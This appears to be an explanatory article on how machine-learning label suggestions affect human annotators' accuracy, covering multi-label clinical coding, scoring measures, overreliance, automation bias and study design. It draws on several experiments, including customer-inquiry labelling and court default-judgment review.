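# AI label suggestions and human accuracy in tasks with many labels

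## Labels, suggestions and reliance

AI label suggestions are labels that a machine-learning model proposes to an annotator, a person who is sorting texts, images or records into categories. The annotator makes the final choice. Annotators include crowd workers who tag customer messages for training chatbots, medical coders who turn hospital notes into billing codes, and radiologists who record findings on scans. Their lists of labels may run from a few dozen entries to tens of thousands, more than anyone can keep in mind, so a good suggestion saves them from searching the list.

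AI label suggestions usually make annotators more accurate, mostly because people adopt correct suggestions that they would not have reached alone. However, annotators catch only some of the model's mistakes, and when a suggestion is wrong, they can be less accurate than they would have been without it. The size of both effects depends on the task and on what the annotator sees. Comparing studies requires care because researchers use "many labels", "accuracy" and "overreliance" in more than one sense.

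### Multi-class and multi-label tasks

Classification means putting items into categories from a fixed list. In a multi-class task, the annotator picks exactly one label for each item. *Multiclass and multilabel algorithms*, a manual page for the programming library scikit-learn, gives the example of classifying pictures of fruit, where a fruit can be an apple or a pear but not both. In a multi-label task, the annotator can give an item any number of labels, including none.

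Hospital coding is a very large multi-label task. After a patient goes home, a coder translates the discharge summary into codes from ICD-10-CM, the US catalogue of diagnoses. Shing, Moriarty and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding*, report that the catalogue has roughly 72,000 billable codes and that the inpatient records they used have 14.5 codes per stay. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) formally defines the answer as a subset of the catalogue, or equivalently a string of ones and zeros with one digit for each code. In practice, coders look up the conditions in the summary instead of considering every code. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026) lists the steps: find the condition in an alphabetical index, verify the code in a second, tabular list, apply the conventions of the relevant chapter, and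 keep only conditions that affected the patient's care.

In an invented summary, a woman of 78 came in with pneumonia and dehydration. She also has atrial fibrillation, type 2 diabetes and an underactive thyroid, and the ward treated all three. The doctors suspected a blood clot in the lung, but a scan ruled it out. In this simplified example, five codes apply, one for each condition she had and none for the suspected clot.

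Research on large label sets mixes the two kinds of task. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, had crowd workers sort customer inquiries to a phone company under 21 headings such as "Network Complaints". Each inquiry had one right heading, so the task was multi-class. Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, had clinicians mark phrases in medical notes and link each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Linking a single phrase resembles a multi-class choice, but the clinicians also had to decide which phrases to label, and one note can contain more than a hundred of them.

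Results from multi-class tasks, where each item gets exactly one label, do not necessarily hold for multi-label tasks, where any combination may apply, or vice versa. With 21 labels, a multi-class task has 21 possible answers, while a multi-label task has 2²¹, or about 2.1 million. A more important difference in daily work is that multi-label annotators don't know how many labels an item needs and can stop too early, whereas multi-class annotators know to keep looking until they find one that fits.

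Annotators who stop early omit labels that apply. These omissions are hard to spot because there is no assigned code to check. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) looked for them in MIMIC-III, a public set of hospital records, by comparing the assigned codes with those that software predicted from the records' text. It could identify only possible undercoding, because a rigorous count would have required two people to recode every record independently, which was too expensive. Suggestions could reduce omissions by reminding annotators of labels, but they could also increase them. Levy and colleagues worried that people who receive a partly labelled text would take less initiative in adding to it.

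### Forms of suggestion

The simplest suggestion is a single label, the model's best guess, which the annotator accepts or overrules.

A shortlist shows several candidate labels and keeps the full list available. Desmond and colleagues displayed the five most probable labels, with a "View More" button that opened the other sixteen. Levy and colleagues' tool displayed ten concepts next to a search box as soon as a clinician highlighted a phrase. In a multi-class task, at most one entry is right, so the annotator compares the entries with one another. The annotator has to decide on each entry separately in a multi-label task, because any number of entries, including none, may be right.

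Pre-filled labels are already in place when the annotator opens the item. In Levy and colleagues' tool, a box surrounded each pre-labelled phrase, and the clinician could accept the label with one click, change it or delete it. The tool was meant to pre-fill frequent terms that usually have one meaning, such as "hypertension", so that people could concentrate on harder ones. An annotator who ignores a shortlist assigns no labels, but one who ignores pre-filled labels accepts them all if the software keeps whatever isn't deleted.

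A suggestion can also come with a confidence score or an explanation. Desmond and colleagues combined a shortlist with a display of confidence by putting a bar and a percentage beside each heading. Levy and colleagues marked confidence only as high or low. A score helps only if it matches how often the model is right, so about nine in ten of all labels scored at 90% should be correct. Explanations are meant to let the annotator check the basis for the model's suggestion. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, for example, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) highlighted the words in a hotel review that had most influenced a model's verdict that the review was genuine or fake.

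### Scoring a set of labels

Researchers score annotators against a gold standard, a set of reference labels that they treat as correct. In a multi-class task, the share of items labeled correctly is often a sufficient measure. A multi-label answer can be partly right, so researchers can score it in several ways.

Suppose the coder of the invented summary correctly assigns codes for pneumonia, atrial fibrillation and diabetes. The coder also wrongly assigns a code for the blood clot and misses dehydration and the thyroid condition.

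| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of assigned labels that are right | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall | Share of right labels that the coder assigned | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.90/1.35 = 0.67 |
| Jaccard index | Right labels assigned ÷ all labels in either set | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Exact match | 1 if the two sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 |

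F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall, so it is hard to inflate by doing well on only one of them. A coder who assigned only the pneumonia code would have perfect precision and a recall of 0.20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.60, but F1 is 0.33.

Precision and recall can move in opposite directions when coders see suggestions. A long list may remind a coder of a thyroid condition she would have missed, and also lead her to add a clot that the record does not support. A study that reports only recall would measure the first effect but not the second. Total recall, one of Levy and colleagues' measures, is the share of gold-standard annotations for which the clinician found both the phrase and the right concept, so superfluous annotations do not lower it.

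"Accuracy" has several meanings. If it means the share of correct yes-or-no decisions over all possible codes, the coder made three mistakes in 72,000 decisions and scores 99.996%. For one model, *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification* (2025) reports a per-label accuracy of about 0.97 but an exact match of about 0.31. The per-label figure is high because most labels do not apply to most texts, and every label correctly left off counts as a correct decision. *Exploring label correlations using decision templates for ensemble of classifier chains* (2026) uses "accuracy" for the overlap that others call the Jaccard index.

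Studies also differ in how they average F1. A researcher can compute F1 for each document and take the mean, pool all decisions before computing it (micro-averaging), or compute it for each label and take the mean (macro-averaging). Micro-averages mostly reflect common labels, while macro-averages give a rare disease the same weight as high blood pressure. An annotator who is good at common labels and poor at rare ones will score much higher on the micro-average than on the macro-average.

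Faults in the gold standard affect all these scores. Shing and colleagues found that two teams coding the same 110 outpatient notes agreed on only 73% of codes by the Jaccard index. Removing the codes that clinical auditors judged indefensible raised agreement only to 77%. Much of the disagreement was therefore between codes that a professional could defend, so a coder who scores below 1.0 against one team's labels has not necessarily made a mistake.

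### Overreliance and underreliance

Schemmer and colleagues distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude, because either can occur without the other. For example, a customer may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that the advice is the best option available. In labelling, reliance is judged by whether the annotator's answer follows the suggestion. The switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as a common measure, is how often people replace their first answer with the model's, regardless of whether they were wise to switch.

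Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion when the person would have done better without it. Underreliance is rejecting or discounting a right suggestion that would have corrected the person's answer. Many studies use a looser definition that counts every accepted wrong suggestion as overreliance and every rejected right one as underreliance. This includes cases where the suggestion made no difference, such as when a coder accepts a wrong code they would have chosen unaided. To exclude such cases, Schemmer and colleagues have people answer first, then show them the suggestion and ask for a final answer. They count overreliance only when someone starts with the right answer and switches to follow a wrong suggestion.

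From this they derive two rates. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a right first answer and a wrong suggestion in which the final answer stayed right. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and a right suggestion in which the final answer was right. Their experiment had only two possible answers, genuine or fake. With many labels, a person can also abandon a right answer for a third one that is neither their own nor the model's, so a low rate of self-reliance mixes overreliance with confusion.

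Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found the field split. Ten used the looser, "traditional" definition, ten used the stricter one, and two used a third scheme, by Cabitza and colleagues, which classifies cases by whether the technology's influence did good or harm. The same behaviour gets different names:

| First answer | Suggestion | Final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
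|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |

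In the last row, a person has taken good advice, but one of the three schemes still counts this as overreliance. Readers can compare figures from different studies only after checking how each study defines overreliance. The stricter count is more useful for deciding whether to switch suggestions on, because it isolates the harm that the suggestions cause. However, it requires collecting each person's answer before showing the suggestion, and this extra step may change how people treat the suggestion.

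### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is one reason people overrely, although some authors, including Desmond and colleagues, use "automation bias" and "overreliance" almost interchangeably. In automation bias, people look at the machine's output and stop examining the case. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The idea comes largely from research on aviation and health care.

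Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied software that warns of unsafe prescriptions. A participant who obeyed a false alert made a commission error, and one who overlooked a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared made an omission error. In the invented summary, the coder may make both errors by entering the blood clot because the model suggested it and skipping the thyroid condition because the model did not. The skipped code is an omission whatever the cause, but it is evidence of automation bias only if she would have found it working alone.

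Anchoring, as distinct from automation bias, is the pull of a starting point on later judgement. An annotator may study the case carefully but start from the model's answer and adjust too little. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, contrasts clinicians who form their own hypotheses before consulting a system with those who anchor on its output and defer to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a scale and does not claim to have observed two types of clinician. The distinction between the biases affects the choice of remedy. Asking annotators for an answer before they see the model's suggestion directly addresses anchoring, but an annotator who has stopped reading needs a reason to read.

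### Augmentation and complementarity

Augmentation means that an assisted person does better than the same kind of person unassisted. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, is stricter and requires the person and model together to do better than either alone. If P is performance on a chosen measure, augmentation requires P(together) > P(person), and complementarity requires P(together) > max(P(person), P(model)).

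A coder might reach an F1 of 0.60 alone and 0.70 with suggestions from a model that scores 0.75 by itself. The suggestions help the coder, but the hospital would get better codes from the model alone. This is augmentation without complementarity, and it is the usual pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that, on average, people working with generative AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone.

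An annotator who accepts every suggestion is exactly as accurate as the model. To do better, she has to overrule the model and correct more labels than she spoils. For example, if a model labels 80 of 100 items correctly, and she corrects 8 of its 20 errors but spoils 5 of its correct labels, 83 labels end up correct. If she corrects 8 but spoils 10, only 78 are correct, fewer than if she had accepted every suggestion. Improving on the model gets harder as the model becomes more accurate, because she has fewer errors to correct and more correct labels she could spoil.

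In multi-label work, whether a coder and model together outperform the better of the two alone also depends on the measure. The model may have higher recall and the coder higher precision, so the team must be compared with the model on recall and with the coder on precision. A team can then beat both on F1 without beating the model on recall, which matters most where missing a finding does more harm than adding a superfluous one.

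## How to test whether suggestions improve accuracy

### People alone, the model alone and both together

A full test compares the accuracy of people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model's suggestions, all on the same items. Measuring the model alone takes little extra work, since researchers already have to run it on every item to produce the suggestions. Even so, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) note in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* that many studies check only whether people do better with suggestions than without them.

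Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.1 and designed for a Los Angeles court. The court handles default judgments, which are rulings in a debt collector's favour when the debtor has not responded. Law students marked whether each case satisfied each of seven legal requirements. This resembles a multi-label task with seven labels, except that the form requires an answer for every label in turn. The table shows two of the requirements beside two multi-class tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. In that experiment, people classified hotel reviews and bird photographs with the same interface and equally accurate models.

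| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Checking the date of last payment | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Checking the request against the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Suggestions helped on all four tasks, but the first and last columns alone would not reveal that the model working by itself was more accurate than assisted people on the hotel reviews and the check against the complaint. On the payment date, assisted students outscored unassisted students by 10 points, and the model alone outscored them by 9. The two solo scores do not predict the combined score, which fell between them for the hotel reviews and exceeded both for the birds.

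A study needs a people-alone arm to show whether suggestions helped. If a hospital measures its coders' accuracy only after switching suggestions on and gets 78%, it can't tell whether accuracy rose from 75% or fell from 85%. A study without a model-alone arm can show that people do better with suggestions than without them (augmentation), but not that they also do better than the model alone (complementarity). The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, assisted people scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of people alone and the model alone.

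The unassisted arm should also resemble current practice. Worledge and colleagues gave both groups training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, whereas the court's attorneys average about four minutes. Their unassisted students rejected more defective cases than the court had, so the gain over the court's usual work could be larger than the gain they measured. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers answer questions with and without help from GPT-5-mini. Workers in the unassisted arm could search the internet and use other AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI exclusively. That arm is a useful comparison because it represents how such people work today, but it does not measure what they can do unaided.

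### Different people, or the same person twice

Researchers can assign different people to different conditions, as Worledge and colleagues did, or ask the same person for an answer before and after the suggestion. Raees and Papangelis found the before-and-after method in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Four showed the suggestion from the start, and some used both methods.

When one group of people works with suggestions and a different group works without them, the assisted group sees each item and its suggestion together, as in most real work. But the groups may differ by chance, so the test needs many people, and it cannot show whether a suggestion changed a particular person's mind. Worledge and colleagues therefore estimated overreliance for whole groups. For the requirements the assistant got wrong, they compared how often assisted students overruled it with how often unassisted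 students answered correctly.

The before-and-after method compares each person's answers before and after they see the suggestion, so it removes differences between people and records every switch. But it makes annotators study the item before they see the suggestion. People who open a record with pre-filled labels can skip that step, so the test can underestimate overreliance in daily use. It can also overestimate the benefit of suggestions, because people may correct some mistakes just by looking again. A control group that answers twice without seeing suggestions can measure this effect.

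Whether people answer before or after seeing the model's prediction seems to change their behaviour. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the model's prediction immediately, and others gave their own answer first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered first followed the model at a rate closer to the ideal, but they were slightly worse at choosing which predictions to follow.

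A compromise is to have every annotator label some items with suggestions and others without, and to swap the two sets between annotators. This keeps the working order realistic and still compares each person with themselves. But annotators may carry over what they learn from the suggestions to the items without them.

### Gains from right suggestions, losses from wrong ones

The overall change in accuracy combines a gain and a loss, and researchers can separate them by sorting items according to whether the model's suggestion is right. Let p be the share of items with a right suggestion. On those items, let h_r be the accuracy of unassisted people and a_r that of assisted people. On items with a wrong suggestion, let the two accuracies be h_w and a_w. Then:

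- Unassisted accuracy = p × h_r + (1 − p) × h_w
- Assisted accuracy = p × a_r + (1 − p) × a_w

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the change:

**p(a_r − h_r) + (1 − p)(a_w − h_w)**

Suppose the model is right on 80% of items, and that its suggestions raise human accuracy from 80% to 90% on those items but lower it from 55% to 30% on the rest. Overall human accuracy then changes by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25 = 8 − 5 = +3 points, from 75% to 78%, which is still below the 80% the model would score alone.

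If G is the gain on right suggestions and L the loss on wrong ones, the two cancel out when the model's accuracy, p, equals L/(G + L). Here that is 25/35, or about 0.71, so if G and L stayed the same, a model that is right less than 71% of the time would make annotators less accurate. But annotators who rarely see the model fail may check it less, which could raise L. If L rose to 40 points and G stayed the same, the break-even point would rise to 0.80, which is this model's accuracy.

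For items where the suggestion is wrong, a test needs to measure people's accuracy both with and without suggestions, because items that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Xu and colleagues showed assisted people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The model's own answer was right on only 46 of them.

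| Model's answer | Questions | People alone | People with suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

The formula reproduces the total, since 0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9. Unassisted people also did much worse on the items the model got wrong, so the assisted scores alone, 60.9% and 24.6%, don't show that wrong suggestions caused the gap. Xu and colleagues interpret the small, statistically insignificant change on those items as a sign of overreliance. Strictly, overreliance requires people to do worse than they would have done alone, and on average these people did not. Some may have been misled while others benefited, since the second of the two answers could be right when the model's main answer was wrong. A test of shortlists should therefore separate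 items where the right label is on the list from items where it is missing.

An overall gain can also occur without people getting better at catching the model's errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to a model's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

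### When the score stays the same but the errors change

In a multi-label task, suggestions can change which labels annotators miss without changing precision or recall. Suppose ten labels, A to J, apply to a record. Working alone, an annotator finds seven of them and adds one false label. If the model pre-fills six correct labels, A to F, and two false ones, she keeps the six, deletes one false label, overlooks the other, and adds only G from the four the model missed. She again ends with seven correct labels and one false one, but the three she misses are all labels the model missed.

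| | Alone | With pre-filled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels that the model suggests (A–F) | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Right labels that the model misses (G–J) | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| False labels | 1, her own | 1, the model's |
| Precision | 7/8 = 0.875 | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| Recall | 7/10 = 0.70 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

The same decomposition works for recall, with labels in place of items: 0.6 × (6/6 − 4/6) + 0.4 × (1/4 − 3/4) = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. Her recall did not change because she gained two labels that the model suggested and lost two that it did not.

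If suggestions lead annotators to miss labels, the problem matters most when several people label the same data. Two unassisted annotators will often miss different labels, so each can catch some that the other missed. If both start from the same pre-filled labels, they are more likely to miss the same ones, and a second review catches fewer omissions. Researchers can detect the problem by measuring recall separately for correct labels that the model suggested and those it missed, and by counting how many false labels came from the model.

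A test that compares each annotator's labels before and after seeing the suggestions would probably miss the labels that suggestions cause people to omit. An annotator who has already entered a label has little reason to delete it just because the model did not suggest it. The omissions occur when annotators see the pre-filled labels first and stop looking for others. To measure them, as Levy and colleagues did in clinical notes, researchers need some annotators who start with the suggestions and some who never see them.

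### Measures of appropriate reliance

The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that people follow, is easy to record but shows little about accuracy on its own. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, published in 2022, gives the example of a model that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. With only two possible answers, the person's accuracy is 100% if they reject exactly the wrong suggestions, and 33.3% if all the suggestions they reject are right. With many labels, rejecting exactly the wrong suggestions does not guarantee 100%, because the person still has to find the right label. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, add that one change to a system can raise accuracy by making people follow the model more, while another can raise it equally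 by making them follow it less.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of whether people rely on AI suggestions appropriately. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected after a right suggestion, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that they kept after a wrong one. In the hotel-review experiment, people who saw no explanations had an RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. They resisted most bad advice but also ignored most of the good advice they needed. Researchers should report both rates, since a change can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 study, found that example-based explanations raised RAIR compared with feature-based ones, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

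Neither rate includes p, so a high RAIR and RSR do not show how accurate people will be. In a two-answer task, if people keep their answer whenever the model agrees, the gain on right suggestions is (1 − h_r) × RAIR and the loss on wrong ones is h_w × (1 − RSR). Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that their model was right on exactly half, although its usual accuracy was 86%. People's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% when they saw the model's suggestions without explanations. If people had responded to suggestions the same way at the model's usual accuracy, and were equally accurate on their own whether the model was right or wrong, the formulas imply a rise of about 9 points. They designed the experiment to study reliance, and its overall accuracy is weak evidence of what would happen in use.

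RAIR and RSR also leave out cases where the person and the model are both wrong at first. With many labels, a wrong suggestion can still help by pointing to the right part of the list. Xu and colleagues noticed that when people answered correctly despite two wrong suggestions, one of the two was often close to the right answer and easy to correct. Both rates can also rest on very few cases. In the earlier example with p = 0.8, an annotator who labels 100 items sees 20 wrong suggestions and would have labeled 11 of those items correctly on her own, so her RSR depends on 11 decisions.

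Guo and colleagues separate two faults: following the model too often or too rarely, and following it on the wrong items. They look only at cases where the model and the person's first answer differ, and define reliance as the probability that the final answer is the model's. Overreliance then means following the model more often than an ideal decision-maker would. Their method compares four scores:

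- S, the better of the two solo scores, person or model
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the item and both answers and always picks the one more likely to be right
- M, the score of an ideal decision-maker who must follow the model exactly as often as the real person does
- B, the real person's score with suggestions

From these they calculate:

- Reliance loss = (R − M) ÷ (R − S)
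- Discrimination loss = (M − B) ÷ (R − S)

Suppose S is 80, R is 88, M is 86 and B is 78. Reliance loss is 2/8 = 0.25, and discrimination loss is 8/8 = 1. The person follows the model about as often as she should, but on the wrong items, so telling her to trust it less would achieve little. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used four-option questions from a law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People did follow the model too often, but most of the lost accuracy came from failing to tell good advice from bad.

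The difference R − S is also worth estimating in a pilot, because it is the most that combining human and AI judgments could add to accuracy. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the difference was so small that people and the AI together could hardly have outperformed the better of the two alone.

This method also fits long label lists imperfectly, because it assumes that the final answer is either the person's first answer or the model's, never a third label. R is also hard to estimate when every item is a different text, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to the results effectively knows each answer in advance, which makes the estimate too high. Guo and colleagues used this upper estimate for their main results and checked them against a lower estimate, which they got by grouping similar items.

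### Gold standards, small samples and repeated answers

Random errors in the gold standard make real differences look smaller. In a yes-or-no task where a share e of the gold labels is wrong at random, the measured difference between two arms is the true difference times (1 − 2e). With 10% errors, a gain of 5 points shrinks to 4. Errors that resemble the model's own are worse, because copying the model's mistakes then counts as correct. Such errors are likely when people used a model to make the gold standard.

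Worledge and colleagues had three research assistants label each case independently and took the majority answer. They measured agreement before the vote with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where they could calculate it. A majority vote removes many careless errors, but not errors that most of the assistants make.

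Defects were also rare, and two requirements had none, so a reviewer who approved everything would have had perfect accuracy on those two. For the check against the complaint, accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%, while the share of defects that students caught rose from 61% to 94%. Worledge and colleagues caution that this second increase comes from only one or two cases. A test of whether people catch rare problems needs to include enough of them, even if researchers have to add some deliberately and reweight the results.

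Detecting small overall gains requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 75% to 78% in the earlier example, at the usual 5% significance level, a study with different people in each arm needs about 3,100 independent answers per arm. The separate effects of right and wrong suggestions are larger, so they need fewer answers. For the same chance of detection, the 10-point gain needs about 200 answers per arm on items where the suggestion is right, and the 25-point loss needs about 60 on items where it is wrong. Researchers with a modest sample can therefore find that wrong suggestions do harm but be unable to tell whether suggestions help overall. Xu and colleagues also tested a rule that chose between the model's answer and the people's. It beat the model alone by 0.4 points on 952 questions, or about four questions. They put the study's chance of detecting an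 effect of that size at 5.4%, barely above the 5% false-positive rate.

The number of different items matters as well as the number of people. Vaccaro and colleagues found studies that estimated accuracy from as few as 15 items. If a thousand people label the same 15 items, the study can measure accuracy on those items precisely, but another 15 may be much easier or harder.

Answers by the same person are not independent either, because a careful annotator tends to be careful throughout. If each person gives m answers, and any two answers from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n answers carry about as much information about average accuracy as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 annotators, 40 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,200 answers are equivalent to about 400 independent ones. With the same correlation and number of answers per person, the study that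 needed 3,100 independent answers per arm would need about 9,200 per arm, from about 230 annotators.

Published analyses often overlook that answers from the same person, or to the same question, are related. Xu and colleagues give a range of 52.9% to 68.8% for assisted accuracy on the 46 questions the model answered correctly. That is about the range 138 independent answers would give, but these were three answers to each question, from people who each answered several. Worledge and colleagues compared 204 pairs of reviews of the same cases, which allows for some cases being harder than others, but they describe no adjustment for each student reviewing up to 12 cases. Guo and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of single answers. Drawing whole annotators instead, with all their answers, would preserve the link between answers by the same person. Another remedy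 is a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives every annotator and every item its own baseline.

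## Suggesting one label from a long list

When each item has exactly one right label, suggestions usually make people more accurate, sometimes even when the model's first choice is wrong more than half the time. The harm from wrong suggestions is less certain, because most experiments do not show how unassisted people did on the items the model got wrong.

### Customer requests under 21 headings

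Desmond and colleagues divided 54 crowd workers into three groups and had them label inquiries that a phone company had received. Each worker first labelled 21 typical inquiries and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The worker then labelled 79 more without feedback, for a bonus of two cents per correct label. One group saw all 21 labels in alphabetical order. The other two groups saw a model's shortlist of five labels and could open the full list.

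Both models used label spreading, a method that starts from a few labelled examples and passes their labels on to similar texts. The weak model started from 21 examples, one per heading, and the stronger model from 221.

| | No suggestions | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 19 | 18 | 17 |
| Model's first choice right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
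| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per item | 9.4 s | 8.8 s | 9.1 s |

Both assisted groups were more accurate than unassisted workers and much more accurate than the model's first choices, so this is a case of complementarity. Complementarity was possible with such poor models because a shortlist contains more information than a single suggestion. The weak model's first choice was wrong on 56% of items, but for three-quarters of those the right heading was elsewhere on the list, and workers could recognise it.

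The two gains were 7 and 6 points, and only the weak model's was statistically significant. With fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment was too small to distinguish a gain of this size reliably from chance, let alone to show that the weak model helped more.

### Whether the workers over-relied

Desmond and colleagues had expected the more accurate model to make workers more accurate. When it did not, they took this as a sign that workers judged the suggestions for themselves and did not over-rely on them. They also noted that workers chose the stronger model's first suggestion on 64% of items and the weak model's on 45%, so workers seemed to notice which model was better.

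Neither argument is strong. People who can tell good suggestions from bad should benefit from a better model, so equal accuracy with better and worse models is a reason to doubt that they can. People can also accept suggestions about as often as the model is right, even if many of the suggestions they accept are wrong.

In the same paper, when the first suggestion was wrong, workers still chose it 11% of the time with the weak model and 26% of the time with the stronger one. The weak model was wrong on 56% of items, so accepted wrong suggestions made up 0.56 × 11%, or about 6% of all answers. The other 39 percentage points of agreement were with right suggestions. The weak model's first suggestion was right on 44% of items, so workers accepted about 88% of its right suggestions.

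| | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| First suggestion right: workers chose it | about 88% | about 90% |
| First suggestion wrong: workers chose it | 11% | 26% |
| First suggestion wrong: workers found the right label | about 72% | about 60% |

Workers therefore distinguished right suggestions from wrong ones with both models. But workers with the stronger model did worse on the items it got wrong, which cancelled the benefit of getting more right suggestions. If they had still found the right label on 72% of those items, their overall accuracy would have been about 83% instead of 78%. Accepted wrong suggestions account for roughly 30% of all mistakes in the weak-model group and about half in the stronger-model group.

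This pattern suggests that people relied too much on the stronger model. But the inquiries it still got wrong may be the ones where two headings nearly fit, and people might choose the same wrong heading without help. All three groups labelled the same 79 inquiries, so the unassisted group's answers to the ones the stronger model got wrong could show which explanation is right, but Desmond and colleagues do not report those answers.

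Desmond and colleagues suggest that the confidence scores beside the headings explain this result. The weak model often gave very high scores, whether it was right or wrong. They think its conspicuous mistakes made workers wary, while the stronger model's more cautious scores made its mistakes believable. One worker did complain of suggestions that were "clearly way off the mark and had very high confidence", but this worker was using the stronger model. They did not test the explanation, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the scores because the two models also differed in accuracy and in which items they got wrong. A test would have to show different people the same suggestions with different scores.

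### When the right label is not on the shortlist

The shortlist left out the right heading on 14% of items with the weak model and 6% with the stronger one. Workers could get these items right only by opening the full list.

Workers opened the list more often than they needed to, on 29% of items with the weak model and 17% with the stronger one. So the right heading was already in view at least half of the times they opened the list with the weak model, and almost two-thirds of the times with the stronger one. Some may have overlooked the heading, and others may have wanted to check the alternatives.

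| | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when workers kept to the shortlist | 84% | 81% |
| Accuracy when they opened the full list | 66% | 60% |
| Time when they kept to the shortlist | 6.5 s | 7.2 s |
| Time when they opened the full list | 14.7 s | 18.4 s |

Accuracy was lower after workers opened the list, but opening it did not necessarily cause the mistakes, since people look further when an item is hard. Desmond and colleagues do not give separate results for items whose right heading was missing from the shortlist, so it is unknown how often workers noticed this or how many settled for the nearest of the five headings.

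The extra time has a clearer cause: the full list was sorted by the model's confidence, so its order changed with every inquiry and workers could not learn where a heading was. Some used their browser's search instead. Desmond and colleagues recommend showing the complete list in alphabetical order next to the shortlist. This would also remove the extra click, which may improve accuracy if people paid by the item avoid clicking. Another option is to vary the length of the shortlist with the model's uncertainty.

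### Professional document classifiers

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) studied derivative classifiers, technical experts who compare a document with an official guide to decide whether it contains classified information. Their mistakes can release state secrets, whereas crowd workers had little to lose by accepting a wrong heading.

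In the first experiment, 14 of these experts read 24 paragraph-length excerpts about a weapon system and marked each one as classified or unclassified. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one and a quarter with none. The researchers rotated the excerpts between these conditions so that differences between texts would not distort the comparison. The experiment measured the effect of wrong suggestions more directly than Desmond and colleagues did, although it used only two labels rather than a long list.

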